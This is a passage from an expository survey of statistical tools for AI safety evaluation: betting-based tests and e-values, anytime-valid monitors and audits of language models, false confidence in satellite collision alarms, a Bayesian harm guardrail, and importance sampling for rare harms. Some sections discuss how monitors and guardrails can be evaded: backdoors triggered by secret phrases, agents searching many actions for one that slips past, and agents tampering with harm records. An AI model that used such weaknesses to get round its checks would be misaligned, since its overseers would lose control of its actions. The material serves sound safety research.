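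This limit holds however long play lasts. By contrast, a researcher who recalculates an ordinary p-value after every observation and never stops is certain to reject a true hypothesis eventually. A regulator using the betting test can therefore announce in advance that it will reject a claim when the wealth first reaches 20, and stand by that decision even if later bets lose. Someone who reports wealth as a measure of evidence, without a threshold, has to give the current figure.

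Most safety claims cover a range of probabilities. For example, "the failure rate is at least one in a million" is true for a rate of one in a million and for every higher rate. Sceptic can play a separate game against each of these rates, using the same outcomes, and report the lowest wealth. This lowest wealth is an e-process, meaning that if the claim is true, its expected value is at most 1 at any stopping time, whichever rate is the real one. Ville's inequality therefore applies to it too.

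Sceptic can also bet against each possible failure rate separately and keep a list of the rates against which its wealth has never reached 20. This list is a 95% confidence sequence, which means that with probability at least 95% it contains the true rate at every point in the test, however long the test runs, and not just at a sample size fixed beforehand.

### Betting on a safe model

To support the target of one in a million, the developer bets against its denial, the claim that the failure rate is at least one in a million. The boldest strategy stakes everything on a pass every time. A pass then pays 1/0.999999 per unit staked, and n clean queries bring wealth to

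W = (1 − 0.000001)^(−n) ≈ e^(n/1,000,000).

Wealth reaches 20 after about 3.0 million clean queries, the same number the rule of three requires. A single failure before then reduces the developer's wealth to zero. Ramdas and colleagues call this "betting the farm" and insist on avoiding it, because wealth can never recover from zero, however strong the later evidence.

A more cautious developer can tune the bet to a failure rate below the target. The payoff for each outcome is its probability at that lower rate divided by its probability at one in a million, so wealth equals the ratio in Bukkapatnam and Karuturi's sequential test. If the lower rate is the true one, this bet makes the logarithm of wealth grow as fast as possible on average. With a bet tuned to one in ten million, each clean query raises wealth by about 0.00009%, and each failure divides it by ten. Without failures, wealth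 reaches 20 after about 3.3 million queries. Each failure adds about 2.6 million to the number of clean queries needed.

The table gives the number of queries the developer needs before rejecting the denial at the 5% level.

| Failures | Sample size fixed in advance | Everything staked on passes | Bet tuned to one in ten million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 million | 3.0 million | 3.3 million |
| 1 | 4.7 million | Never | 5.9 million |
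| 2 | 6.3 million | Never | 8.4 million |

The figures in the last column are higher because this method lets the bettor check at any time and continue after a failure. If the true rate is one in ten million, the cautious bettor is certain to reach 20, after about 4.5 million queries on average. If the model fails once in two million queries, the same bet loses money in the long run, even though the model meets the target. A bet tuned to one in two million would gain, but it would need 6.0 million clean queries to reach 20.

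No betting strategy can reach the required wealth in fewer than 3.0 million queries, and no other sequential method can finish sooner, for the same reason. After 10,000 clean queries, the highest possible wealth is 1.01. Betting therefore doesn't reduce the number of queries needed to rule out rare events.

Betting makes it easier to combine tests. Suppose the developer runs 1.5 million queries without a failure and stops with a wealth of 4.5. Encouraged by this, an outside evaluator runs another 1.5 million fresh queries, also without a failure. Multiplying the two results gives about 20. This is valid even though the second test would not have happened if the first had gone badly. If both teams had used the same queries, they could only average their results, which would leave them at 4.5.

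### Betting on an unsafe model

After release, the developer claims that the model fails at most once in a million queries, and a monitor bets on failure. If the bet is designed for a failure rate of one in 10,000, each failure multiplies the monitor's wealth by 100, and each query without a failure reduces it by about 0.01%.

Suppose the first failure comes at query 1,000. Wealth has fallen to 0.91 by then, and the failure raises it to about 91, past the alarm level of 20. A single failure in the first 16,000 queries triggers an alarm. A model that fails once in 10,000 queries has about an 80% chance of failing that early, compared with 1.6% for a model that meets the claim.

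A monitor with a guarantee against false alarms can still be bad at detecting real failures. *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (2026) gives the extreme example of a bet that pays 1 whatever happens, which is fair but never gains. A badly tuned bet can be nearly as useless. If the model fails once in 100,000 queries, ten times more often than claimed, the monitor tuned to one in 10,000 loses money in the long run. It loses on every clean query, and failures are too rare to make up the losses. A bet tuned to one in 100,000 would gain, and would usually raise the alarm after two or three failures.

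Old losses can also delay the alarm. A million clean queries would reduce the monitor's wealth so far that it would take 23 failures in quick succession to reach 20. If the model became dangerous after those queries, the alarm would come much too late. The usual remedy is to divide the starting capital among many bets that begin at different times. A bet that begins just before the model becomes dangerous, with a thousandth of the capital, needs to grow 20,000-fold to reach 20, which takes three failures.

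Even the best of these monitors gains only when a failure occurs, so it raises the alarm after the harm is done. This may be acceptable for rude answers but not for a catastrophe. To get a warning beforehand, the developer has to bet on something more common that tends to precede the catastrophe, such as partial answers to dangerous requests. Suppose the developer claims that these appear in at most one in 1,000 conversations, and the true rate rises to one in 100. A bet tuned to the new rate would typically raise the alarm within a few hundred conversations. The warning is useful only if the precursor becomes more common before the catastrophe, which Ville's inequality does not guarantee.

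### What the winnings refer to

The game requires only that, under the tested claim, each bet is fair given everything that has happened so far. The queries need not be independent, and the model can change between them. This flexibility weakens the conclusion. A developer who reaches 20 has evidence against the claim that every query played had at least a one-in-a-million chance of failing. That claim is false if even one query had a smaller chance, and the others may have had a much larger one.

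A developer who asked three million questions about baking bread would win the game but learn almost nothing about how the model responds to requests for help with weapons. Groups of ten paraphrases that always pass or fail together also cause a problem. Once the first has passed, the other nine cannot fail, so the tested claim is trivially false and the developer wins nine bets out of ten without risk. To draw a conclusion about the failure rate p, the developer still needs fresh queries from the stated population and a model that stays the same.

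*Conformal Selective Acting* (2026), a method for limiting the errors of language models that act only when they are confident enough, uses a bet of this kind. Under the "unsafe" hypothesis, the expected error is at or above the tolerated level at every step. Large wealth is evidence that the expected error was below that level on at least one step, but doesn't show that this was true of every step or will be true of the next.

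The asymmetry helps the monitor, because evidence against "every query had at most a one-in-a-million chance of failing" is evidence that at least some queries were more dangerous than the developer promised. That is enough to justify an alarm.

Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, examine this asymmetry for auditors who look for weak spots. At each step, the auditor picks a group of inputs that the system seems likely to handle badly, draws a case from it and bets that the system performs below a required standard. If the auditor's wealth grows large, this shows that the system has a failure mode, meaning a sufficiently common group of inputs on which it performs below the standard. The auditor can choose the groups in any way and stop at any time.

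Poor results for this auditor do not show that the system is sound, so Zhou and colleagues add a second game. It is played against the claim that the auditor will find a failure mode within a given number of cases and stay on it. Winning this game means the system has passed this particular audit. They prove that no valid test can do better than chance at establishing a pass before the auditor has examined that many cases. They also prove that, as the number of cases grows, passing becomes equivalent to having no failure mode, but only if the auditor's strategy is certain to find a failure mode eventually if one exists.

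Their experiments show why that condition matters. They gave a simulated system a weakness in chemistry questions, and auditors who had fixed their sampling plan in advance often passed it. An auditor who knew about the weakness needed only 15 to 25 cases to expose it. They also audited a real system that extracts facts about patients' circumstances, such as housing and substance use, from clinical notes. Its agreement with human readers was 88% overall, but ranged from 58% to 100% across categories. Without being told the categories, an adaptive auditor learned to focus on the weakest ones. These failures were common, affecting groups that make up at least 5% of cases. A few dozen observations would not reveal a failure that happens once in a million.

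A tester can choose prompts unevenly and still draw a conclusion about the whole population, if the probability of choosing each prompt is known. *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (2026) describes a bet in which the tester uses earlier results to decide which prompts to label next. A predictor first guesses the label of every prompt. When the tester labels a prompt, the error in the guess is divided by the ratio of that prompt's probability of being chosen to its probability under uniform sampling. If the prompt was ten times as likely to be chosen as under uniform sampling, its error counts a tenth as much. This weighting keeps the estimate correct on average.

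### Wealth, Bayes factors and p-values

An e-value is the result of a bet whose expected payoff is at most 1 if the tested claim is true. Sceptic's wealth at the end of a game is an e-value. *E-values as statistical evidence* (Chugg, Ramdas and Grünwald, 2026) compares e-values with p-values, likelihood ratios and Bayes factors on 21 criteria that different schools of statistics have proposed.

When the tested claim specifies a single probability, a Bayes factor against it is also an e-value. The prior on the alternatives becomes a betting strategy, so a failure rate with 10% of the prior weight gets 10% of the money. Ramdas and colleagues stress that these weights need not be anyone's beliefs. Poorly chosen weights make the wealth grow slowly, but Ville's inequality still holds.

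The flat prior from the earlier sections is a poor strategy for betting against "at least one in a million". It puts nearly all of the money on rates far above the target, and that money is lost in the first few thousand clean queries. Wealth would reach 20 only after about 19.8 million clean queries, compared with 3.3 million for the bet tuned to one in ten million. A developer using this strategy would run far more tests than necessary but would be no more likely to certify an unsafe model.

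When the tested claim covers many probabilities, a Bayes factor is usually not an e-value. Under a flat prior, 10,000 clean queries favoured "never fails" over the tested claim, "sometimes fails", by a factor of 10,001. But a model that fails once in a million queries also fits the tested claim, and it has a 99% chance of passing all 10,000. If the Bayes factor were the payoff of a bet against the claim, someone betting on this model could expect to turn 1 into about 9,900 even though the claim is true. Such a bet is fair only on average over the prior.

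This explains a large disagreement between the two methods. A prior with 1% on "never fails" and the rest spread evenly over all failure rates gave a 99% posterior probability of meeting the target after 10,000 clean queries. Someone who used the same prior to bet against the claim that the failure rate is at least one in a million would end with about 0.01 of their starting wealth. The posterior rose because the clean test made high failure rates very unlikely. But the bettor also has to win against a rate of exactly one in a million, and a clean test was almost certain at that rate too.

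For many problems, a special prior on the tested claim does turn the Bayes factor into an e-value. Here that prior puts all its weight on one in a million, which is almost where conservative Bayesian inference puts the weight of its least favourable prior. Both methods protect against the unsafe model that is most likely to pass. Conservative Bayesian inference also needs a defensible belief that the model is safe, but with that belief it gives a probability that the target is met, which wealth alone does not.

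Any e-value can be turned into a p-value by dividing 1 by it, so a wealth of 20 corresponds to a p-value of 5%. Going the other way usually produces a weak bet. An advantage of e-values is that people may decide what is at stake after seeing the result. Grünwald (2024), in *Beyond Neyman-Pearson*, imagines officials who can vaccinate people over 60, everyone over 40 or the whole population. If the vaccine does not work, these choices cost 20, 100 and 500, and the officials want an expected loss of at most 1 in that case. They might choose the boldest option for which the p-value times the loss is no more than 1. If the vaccine is useless, their expected loss is then

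0.04 × 20 + 0.008 × 100 + 0.002 × 500 = 2.6,

more than twice what they wanted.

A decision-maker who chooses the boldest option whose loss is no greater than the e-value keeps the expected loss at or below 1, even if someone proposes the options only after seeing the data. An AI developer could use the same rule to decide how widely to release a model. A wealth of 20 would justify a limited release that would cause a loss of 20 if the model were unsafe. A worldwide release that would cause a loss of 500 would require a wealth of 500, which would take at least 6.2 million clean queries to reach.

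E-values have drawbacks as measures of evidence. Two analysts can bet differently on the same data and report different results, as with the wealths of 1.01 and 0.01 after the same clean test. A low e-value is at best weak support for the tested claim, and a high one need not support the alternative that guided the bets. Chugg and colleagues give the example of computer-generated "random" bits that an ordinary file-compression program can shorten. Each bit saved is equivalent to doubling one's money by betting against the claim that the bits are random, but that is no reason to think the compression program describes how the computer produced them. Likewise, the monitor whose wealth rose to 91 has evidence that the failure rate is above one in a million, but not that it is one in 10,000.

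### Monitoring AI systems by betting

*An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2024) is an early application of betting to language models. The audit is meant for a regulator who has certified a model, can only query it, and wants to know whether its behaviour has changed. It sends the same prompts to the certified model and the current one, and a separate program scores each answer, for example for toxicity. A small neural network learns from earlier batches how the two sets of scores differ and bets on the next batch. If the models behave alike, the bets will not make money on average.

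Richter and colleagues used fine-tuning to remove the safety training from three open models (Llama 3, Gemma and Mistral) and saved ten altered versions of each. With an alarm level of 20 and up to 2,000 prompts, the audit detected almost 80% of even the Llama 3 versions closest to the original, and it needed fewer prompts for larger changes. When they compared each model with itself, false alarms stayed below 5%. The auditor can also set a tolerance, so that small changes do not count.

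The audit is not designed to catch highly isolated changes, such as a backdoor that makes a model misbehave only when a secret phrase appears. Rare catastrophes pose the same difficulty. The audit also needs a program that can score the behaviour, and nobody has a reliable one for deception.

Another approach is to bet that new data no longer resemble the old. In *WATCH*, Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025) bet on the ranks used in conformal prediction, which are all equally likely if nothing has changed. Sceptic bets that some ranks will come up too often, and wealth grows when the model's predictions keep fitting new cases worse than old ones. Each case can raise wealth by at most 50%, so reaching an alarm level of 100 takes at least 12 cases, and one case alone cannot trigger the alarm, however bad it is.

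Changes in the data are often harmless. A hospital's sepsis predictor might be used on younger patients, who are easier to assess, or a new microbe might make its predictions wrong. WATCH estimates how the mix of inputs has changed and adjusts the ranks to account for this, so a harmless change such as younger patients need not raise an alarm. In a test on medical expenditure data, WATCH took an average of 116 observations to detect harmful changes, compared with 537 for an earlier betting method that tracked the model's errors directly. Both methods had a false-alarm limit of 1%. A version without the adjustment was just as fast, so the benefit of the adjustment is fewer needless alarms. The experiments used tabular data and images, and the monitor needed the right answer for each case soon after the prediction.

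Prinster and colleagues later corrected their theory. The first four versions of the paper omitted the assumption that new data may depend on the earlier values but not on their order. Without this assumption, each rank can look perfectly random on its own and still be partly predictable from earlier ranks, so a bet that seems fair may be unfair. The correction did not affect their experiments.

A monitor for a language model rarely has the right answer in time, so it has to rely on a score from another model. *E-valuator* (2025) turns such scores into a bet. After each step of an answer or an agent's task, it estimates how many times more likely the scores so far would be in a failed attempt than in a successful one, and raises an alarm when this ratio is high enough.

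*Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) compared this with a much simpler monitor, which raises an alarm as soon as the score drops below a fixed threshold chosen using earlier examples with known outcomes. On mathematics problems attempted by Claude Haiku 4.5 and Mistral 7B, the simple monitor was competitive. The betting monitors detected more wrong solutions, but much later than the simple monitor, which raised its alarms about halfway through a solution. One betting version exceeded its false-alarm limit on Mistral when that limit was set at 5% or 10%. Ville's inequality applies to the true ratio, but this version used an estimate.

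The simple monitor also has the advantage that its threshold can be set to limit missed detections instead of false alarms, though this causes more false alarms. The betting monitor limits only false alarms, although a missed detection is the more serious error when the harm is catastrophic. The quality of the score limits how well either monitor can perform. On one set of harmful conversations, scored by a model trained for that task, the monitors caught nearly all the harmful answers. On another, scored by a general-purpose safety model, they caught fewer than 80%. Even a 5% false-alarm rate would be hard to accept at scale, because it would interrupt 50,000 of every million harmless conversations.

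After 10,000 clean queries, we can use betting to support this claim: "Assuming the judge is correct, we turned a stake of 1 into 20 by betting against the claim that every query had at least a 3-in-10,000 chance of failing. If that claim were true, we would make at least that much no more than 5% of the time. When we bet against a chance of at least one in a million, we turned 1 into only 1.01."

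## Using a posterior as an alarm: false confidence and cautious guardrails

A monitor that bets on failure raises the alarm only after something has gone wrong. To prevent harm, a system has to judge each action before it happens. One rule is to allow an action if the posterior probability that it will cause harm is low. Satellite operators have used a rule like this for years, but it can fail badly when the data are poor.

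### Why bad tracking makes a satellite look safe

When a satellite is about to pass close to another object in orbit, its operator has to decide whether to move it. Tracking data give an estimate of how far apart the two will be at their closest. Operators turn this estimate into a probability of collision and typically manoeuvre if that probability exceeds a threshold such as one in 10,000.

The calculation starts with a flat prior over the other object's position in a plane perpendicular to the relative motion. The posterior is then a bell-shaped distribution centred on the estimated position, with a standard deviation S that reflects the tracking errors. The objects collide if the true distance between them is less than R, the sum of their radii, so the probability of collision is the share of the posterior that lies within a circle of radius R around the first object.

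Suppose R is 10 metres and the data suggest a miss of 50 metres.

| Position uncertainty (S) | Computed probability of collision |
|---|---|
| 16 m | 0.2% |
| 35 m | 1.5% |
| 200 m | 0.12% |
| 1,600 m | 0.002% |

At first, more uncertainty raises the probability, because the hill spreads out towards the circle. Once the uncertainty passes about 35 metres, the probability falls, because the hill becomes so wide and low that little of it lies over any small circle. Engineers call this probability dilution. Taken at face value, it implies that operators could make a satellite safer by tracking it less accurately.

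*Satellite Conjunction Analysis and the False Confidence Theorem* (Balch, Martin and Ferson, 2017) explains the paradox as a confusion between chance and ignorance. In its example, two satellites are certain to collide until one fires a faulty thruster in a random direction. A stronger push makes a miss more likely because it widens the range of paths the satellite could take. Poor tracking data make only the estimates of its path more uncertain, which doesn't make a miss more likely.

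For a given S, the highest probability an operator can ever compute comes from data that point to a direct hit:

1 − e^(−R²/2S²).

When S is ten times R, this is 0.5%. The operator will then always compute at least 99.5% confidence that the satellites are safe, even if they are about to collide. Balch and colleagues say that ratios above ten are normal, because satellites are a few metres across and their position uncertainties are usually hundreds of metres.

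Operators know that these probabilities tend to be low and set their thresholds accordingly. NASA's collision-avoidance team treated anything above 0.044% as high risk. In a head-on collision, the computed probability is about equally likely to fall anywhere between zero and its maximum, because tracking errors usually make the estimate show a miss. When the uncertainty is 10 times the objects' combined radius, the maximum is 0.5% and the computed probability exceeds NASA's threshold 91.2% of the time. At 20 times the radius, the maximum falls to 0.125% and the chance of detection to 64.8%. Beyond about 34 times the radius, the maximum is below the threshold, so no collision can trigger the alarm. For a combined radius of 5 metres, this happens whenever the uncertainty is above 170 metres.

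Carpenter, Davison and colleagues (2025), in *Inference on the Miss Distance in a Conjunction*, simulated 10,000 predictions for a direct hit with an uncertainty of ten times R. In 2% of them, the computed collision probability was below one in 10,000, a common threshold for dismissing a warning. An operator who took that threshold to be the chance of dismissing a real collision would underestimate that chance by a factor of 200.

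### A reasonable forecast and a poor alarm

The low probability has some justification. Hejduk, Snow and Newman, in *Satellite Conjunction Assessment Risk Analysis for “Dilution Region” Events*, compare it to knowing only that two cars are somewhere in a large car park. They are probably not next to each other. Likewise, most objects that pass near a satellite miss it. Carpenter and colleagues estimate that, before any detailed tracking, the chance of a hit in a typical close approach is about one in a million.

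A low collision probability can therefore be calibrated on average over all close approaches and still fail to warn of the few real collisions. The posteriors of the 18 lucky developers failed in the same way. Hejduk and colleagues, who work with NASA's collision-avoidance programme, accept that a low probability based on poor data supports "no conclusion" about safety. Even the average may be unreliable, since Morris, Hejduk and Newman warn in *Issues with Satellite Collision Risk Aggregation* that adding up these probabilities may not give the long-run frequency of collisions.

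An alarm has to work in the rare cases where the danger is real. An AI guardrail would share the satellite alarm's weakness if it approved unfamiliar actions because harm required narrow conditions and there was little evidence about whether those conditions held.

### The false confidence theorem

Balch and colleagues proved that posteriors of the usual kind always have this weakness for some proposition. If θ is a fixed but unknown quantity whose posterior is a smooth curve with a finite peak, then whatever the true value of θ, some false proposition about it will receive at least 95% belief in at least 99% of possible data sets. The same holds for any other belief level and probability below 100%.

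The proof uses a height h that the posterior's peak exceeds in at most 1% of data sets, and a region around the true value of θ whose size multiplied by h is 5%. A region's posterior probability cannot exceed its size times the height of the peak, so in at least 99% of data sets this region has a posterior probability of at most 5%. In those data sets, the claim that θ lies outside the region has a probability of at least 95%, but it is false because the region contains the true value.

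The same steps apply to the running example. With a flat prior and 10,000 queries, the posterior density never exceeds 10,001. Suppose the true failure rate is 100 in a million. The claim that the rate lies outside the range from 98 to 102 in a million is then false, but it will get at least 96% belief whatever the test results. This is harmless, since nobody needs to know whether the rate is in that range.

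But the argument also applies to a claim the developer does care about, that the model's failure rate meets the target. The rates that meet it make up only one millionth of the possible range, so their posterior probability after this test can never exceed about 1%. A developer who starts with a flat prior will therefore always end the test at least about 99% sure that the model misses the target, even when it meets it. This error is at least cautious, because the small region is the safe one, unlike in the satellite case, where it is the dangerous one.

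Balch and colleagues trace the problem to the rule that probabilities must add up to one. With poor data, an analyst should hesitate to believe either "collision" or "no collision", but lowering the probability of one raises the probability of the other by the same amount.

### Does the theorem matter in practice?

*An exposition of the false confidence theorem* (Carmichael and Williams, 2018) points out that the mere existence of such false propositions is not alarming, and looks for cases where they would cause trouble. The worst cases involved quantities calculated from several unknowns. In one, two unknown averages were 0.1 and 0.01, so their ratio was 10. With 100 noisy measurements of each, the posterior probability of the false claim that the ratio was below 6 or above 14 was at least 95% in over 80% of data sets.

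The distance between two satellites is also calculated from several unknowns, their positions in each direction. Martin (2024), in *Which statistical hypotheses are afflicted with false confidence?*, explains why this matters for "no collision". Suppose the true position is exactly on the edge of the collision circle, and a straight line touches the circle at that point. With a flat prior and bell-shaped errors, the posterior probability of the side of the line away from the circle is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, so it exceeds 95% only 5% of the time. "No collision" includes that whole side plus the area outside the circle on the other side, so its posterior probability is always higher and exceeds 95% more often. The same argument applies to any dangerous region that is convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points.

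Cunen, Hjort and Schweder (2020), in *Confidence in confidence distributions!*, agree that the Bayesian calculation is misleading here but think frequentist methods can fix the problem. Errors in two directions tend to make the measured distance longer than the true one, and converting a flat-prior posterior for position into one for distance adds to this bias. They work with the distance directly. Their confidence in a collision is the chance of measuring a distance at least as large as the observed one if the true distance were exactly R. For a measured distance of 5, an uncertainty of 2.5 and an R of 2, this is 22%, compared with about 5% for the Bayesian method.

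They also simulated satellites that would only just collide, with a true distance of 1.99. As the noise increased, the Bayesian method assigned a higher and higher probability to a miss. Their own method gave a miss more than 95% confidence in only 5% of simulations.

Martin, Balch and Ferson (2021), in *Response to the comment Confidence in confidence distributions!*, replied that this method, called a confidence distribution, is reliable only for claims with a single limit, such as "the distance is less than 2". When they simulated a true distance of 2, the method tended to give high confidence to the false claim that the distance was either at most 1.5 or at least 2.5. They accepted that satellite operators only need claims with a single limit. *Point Mass in the Confidence Distribution* (2023) argues that the theorem does not apply to this method, because the method puts nonzero confidence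 on a single value while the theorem assumes a finite density. The dispute hardly affects a claim that a failure rate is below one in a million, which also has a single limit.

### Beliefs that need not add up to one

Balch and colleagues recommend the Martin–Liu validity criterion, which rules out false confidence for every proposition. Under this criterion, the chance that a method gives a false proposition a belief of 1 − α or more must be at most α. For example, no false claim may receive at least 95% belief more than 5% of the time. Ordinary posteriors cannot meet this requirement for all propositions, so the beliefs in a claim and its negation must be allowed to add up to less than one.

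An ordinary confidence region meets the criterion if we give 95% belief to any proposition that includes the whole 95% region, and no belief to any other. If a false proposition includes the region, the region must have missed the true value, which happens at most 5% of the time. In the running example, the region runs from zero to 3 in 10,000. We therefore give 95% belief to the claim that the failure rate is in that range, but no belief to either "the model meets the target" or "the model misses the target". This describes the evidence better than being 99% sure that the model misses the target.

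The corresponding rule for satellites is to draw a confidence region around each object's predicted position and manoeuvre if the two regions overlap, allowing for the size of the objects. If each region extends to four standard deviations and the operator knows how large the tracking errors tend to be, at most 0.227% of real collisions will go undetected, however poor the tracking data.

A cautious rule produces many false alarms. Hejduk and colleagues examined about 11,000 close approaches by twelve NASA spacecraft, concentrating on cases where poor data had diluted the collision probability. Two days before the closest approach, the usual threshold required 48 manoeuvres, while an overlap rule with 95% regions required 364.

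They recommended keeping the usual threshold because manoeuvres interrupt missions and carry their own risks. Also, about 95% of potential collisions involve debris too small to track, and operators accept that risk whenever they launch a satellite. AI developers could use this argument only if refusing an action were similarly disruptive and risky, and a large risk remained whatever they did.

Carpenter and colleagues propose a less drastic alternative based on a p-value, which measures how compatible the data are with a collision. They suggest acting if it is above about 1%. In tests on 19,317 encounters, altered to create known hits and misses, this approach gave a better trade-off between missed collisions and false alarms than the collision probability did. *Statistical Inference on the Miss Distance Compared to Collision Probability* (2025) shows that the p-value is always higher than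 the collision probability, and reports that using the p-value gave more false alarms on NASA data. Hejduk and Snow write in *Setting the Bar for the Replacement of the Probability of Collision Metric* that the major centres still compare the collision probability with a threshold.

### The worst plausible theory

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, propose a guardrail for AI agents that reacts even when harm is only plausible. Before each action, the guardrail considers many theories of how the world works, each of which gives a probability that the action will cause harm. It then uses the highest probability among the theories that remain plausible, rather than averaging the probabilities weighted by each theory's posterior, as an ordinary Bayesian would.

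Bengio and colleagues compare the theories to a committee in which one unknown member is right. Suppose there are 100 equally credible members, of whom 99 think an action is harmless and one thinks it has a 50% chance of causing harm. Their average estimate is 0.5%, so a guardrail with a 1% limit would allow the action, even though the risk is 50% if the lone member is right. A guardrail that used the highest estimate would block it.

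But some conceivable theory predicts disaster from every action, so the guardrail must discard implausible theories without discarding the true one. If the data are independent draws from a fixed source and the prior gives the true theory some weight, the true theory will eventually have the highest posterior. From then on, the guardrail can pick the theory with the largest product of posterior and harm probability. If that theory is not the true one, its posterior is lower, so it must assign harm a higher probability than the true theory does. Bengio and colleagues do not say how much data this takes, and an agent's data are rarely independent, because earlier results influence what it does next.

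The main bound does not require independence. The guardrail ranks theories by posterior probability and keeps each one whose posterior is at least a fraction α of the combined posterior of that theory and all those ranked above it. This combined posterior cannot exceed one, so the guardrail keeps any theory with a posterior of at least α. The bound therefore depends on how far unlucky data can lower the true theory's posterior.

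Let W be one divided by that posterior. After an observation z, Bayes' rule changes W to

W × P_mix(z) / P_true(z),

where P_true(z) is the probability that the true theory gave to z, and P_mix(z) is the average probability that all the theories gave to it, weighted by their posteriors. To find the expected value of the ratio, we multiply it by P_true(z) and sum over the possible observations. P_true(z) cancels, leaving a sum of P_mix(z), which is at most 1. On average, W therefore never grows, which makes it what mathematicians call a supermartingale.

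As in the betting game, W behaves like the wealth of a sceptic who bets against the true theory, using the average prediction as a strategy. By Ville's inequality, the chance that W ever reaches 1/δ times its initial value is at most δ. So with probability at least 1 − δ, the posterior of the true theory never falls below δ times its prior. If α is smaller than that bound, then with the same probability the true theory stays on the list and the guardrail never underestimates the probability of harm from any action.

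The guarantee holds even if the prior is uncalibrated, provided the prior gives some weight to the true theory. To choose α, the developer must also know a lower limit for that weight. With 1,024 equally likely theories and a 5% error allowance, α must be below 0.05/1,024, or about 0.00005. Once the true theory dominates the posterior, a rival drops off the list only when the data are about 20,000 times more probable under the true theory than under the rival.

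In the running example, suppose there are seven equally likely theories, with failure rates of one in ten, one in 100 and so on down to one in ten million. A 5% error allowance requires a cutoff of just under 0.7%. After 10,000 clean queries, the average failure probability is 14 in a million. The guardrail gives 100 in a million, because the theory with a failure rate of one in 10,000 still has an 11% posterior probability, which is above the cutoff.

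After about 450,000 clean queries, the guardrail's answer would fall to one in a million, although the coverage bound requires 3.0 million clean queries to reach the same figure. The guardrail seems to need fewer queries because its list of theories includes no failure rate between one in a million and one in 100,000. A model that fails twice in a million queries would pass the same test 41% of the time, and the guardrail would underestimate its failure rate.

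### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrail in a simple game of chance called a bandit. An agent chooses among ten levers, each with ten features that are either on or off. A hidden list determines which features count toward the reward. There are 1,024 possible lists, and each is a theory. A lever's reward varies randomly around an average equal to the number of those features it has switched on.

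In each game, the agent could pull levers up to 25 times, and it favoured those that seemed likely to give high rewards. If a reward exceeded a set limit, the machine exploded and the game ended. This limit was roughly the average reward expected from the best lever, so the most rewarding choices were also dangerous. The guardrail blocked any lever whose estimated chance of causing an explosion exceeded a chosen threshold.

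Over 10,000 games, the results depended heavily on the plausibility cutoff α. With α close to zero, the guardrail blocked almost everything, so the agent rarely died but earned little reward. With α close to one, the guardrail considered few theories besides the most probable one, rarely blocked a lever, and let the agent die often. Raising α increased the reward at first, but when the guardrail allowed levers with up to a 10% chance of explosion, early deaths eventually reduced it. Intermediate cutoffs performed much like a guardrail that used the average, sometimes better and sometimes worse.

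No deaths occurred under the averaging guardrail when its limit on the chance of an explosion was strict enough. But the game suited it unusually well, because the researchers drew the hidden lists from the same flat prior that the agent used. The experiment did not test a badly wrong prior, or harm as rare as one in a million.

Even a guardrail that used the true theory allowed many deaths when its limit was a 10% chance of explosion per pull. At that risk, 25 pulls give a 93% chance of at least one explosion. With a correct bound on the risk of each action, the developer still has to decide how much total risk to allow.

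In a separate test, the agent pulled levers at random with no guardrail, and the researchers compared the estimated chances of explosion with the true ones. At loose cutoffs, the estimates fell below the true chances less often than the theory allowed. But for levers with a true 50% chance of exploding, the estimates were usually too low. The overall error rate was low because of the less dangerous levers. An audit that checked only how often the estimates were too low overall could therefore approve a guardrail that usually underestimates the risk of the most dangerous actions.

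### From a theorem to a working guardrail

Bengio and colleagues list excessive caution among the problems to solve before anyone could use this guardrail in practice. A theory might agree with the truth about everything observed so far but predict disaster from an action that nobody has tried. More data of the same kind will never rule it out, so the guardrail may block a harmless action forever. Bengio and colleagues suggest that a mentor could demonstrate safe behaviour to the agent.

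Another problem is computation. The bandit had only 1,024 theories, but a realistic system would have far too many to check one by one. Bengio and colleagues therefore expect to use neural networks to estimate the posterior and search for the most alarming plausible theory. If the search misses that theory, the estimated harm can only be too low.

An agent might also learn to exploit such errors. The exact bound holds for every action at once, so an agent gains nothing by searching through many actions for one that gets past it. An approximate estimator doesn't have this guarantee. If it has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of missing each dangerous action, an agent that tries 5,000 of them has over a 99% chance of finding at least one that passes.

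The agent could also tamper with the record of harm. Suppose one theory predicts when harm occurs and another predicts when someone records it. As long as the records are accurate, no data can distinguish the two theories, and a small enough α will probably keep both on the list. If the first theory counts tampering as harm, the guardrail can block the first attempt. But if an attempt succeeds, the false records will count as evidence against the first theory, and the guardrail may eventually discard it.

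## Estimating harms too rare for ordinary sampling

The methods described so far cannot establish a harm rate as low as one in a million from 10,000 clean queries unless the evaluator starts with a strong prior belief. Otherwise, they require about 3 million tests. Researchers have therefore tried to estimate rare harms from data that carry more information than a count of failures, such as the probabilities a model assigns to its own words. These methods need fewer tests, but each replaces the missing data with an assumption.

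Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, called this problem low probability estimation. The task is to estimate how often a model's output has some property, over a precisely specified distribution of inputs, when random sampling would almost never find an example. *Probabilistic Methods*, part of a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, argues that the problem matters partly because a system that wants to escape human supervision might misbehave only in the rare cases where supervision is sure to fail.

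### Sampling from a less safe version of the model

To estimate a one-in-a-million rate of harm to within about 10% by ordinary sampling, a developer would need to see about 100 harmful outputs, which would take about 100 million samples. Importance sampling reduces the number of samples needed by drawing them from a second model that produces harmful outputs much more often, then correcting for the difference between the two models.

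Let P(x) be the probability that the original model gives the output x to a query, and Q(x) the probability that the unsafe version gives it. The judge's verdict h(x) is 1 for a harmful output and 0 otherwise. After k samples from the unsafe version, the estimate is

(1/k) × Σ h(xᵢ) P(xᵢ)/Q(xᵢ).

Suppose half of the unsafe version's outputs are harmful, and the unsafe version is 500,000 times as likely as the original to produce each of them. Each harmful output then counts as two in a million, and averaging over all the samples gives an estimate of one in a million for the original's rate of harmful outputs. This estimate is correct on average if the unsafe version can produce every harmful output that the original can.

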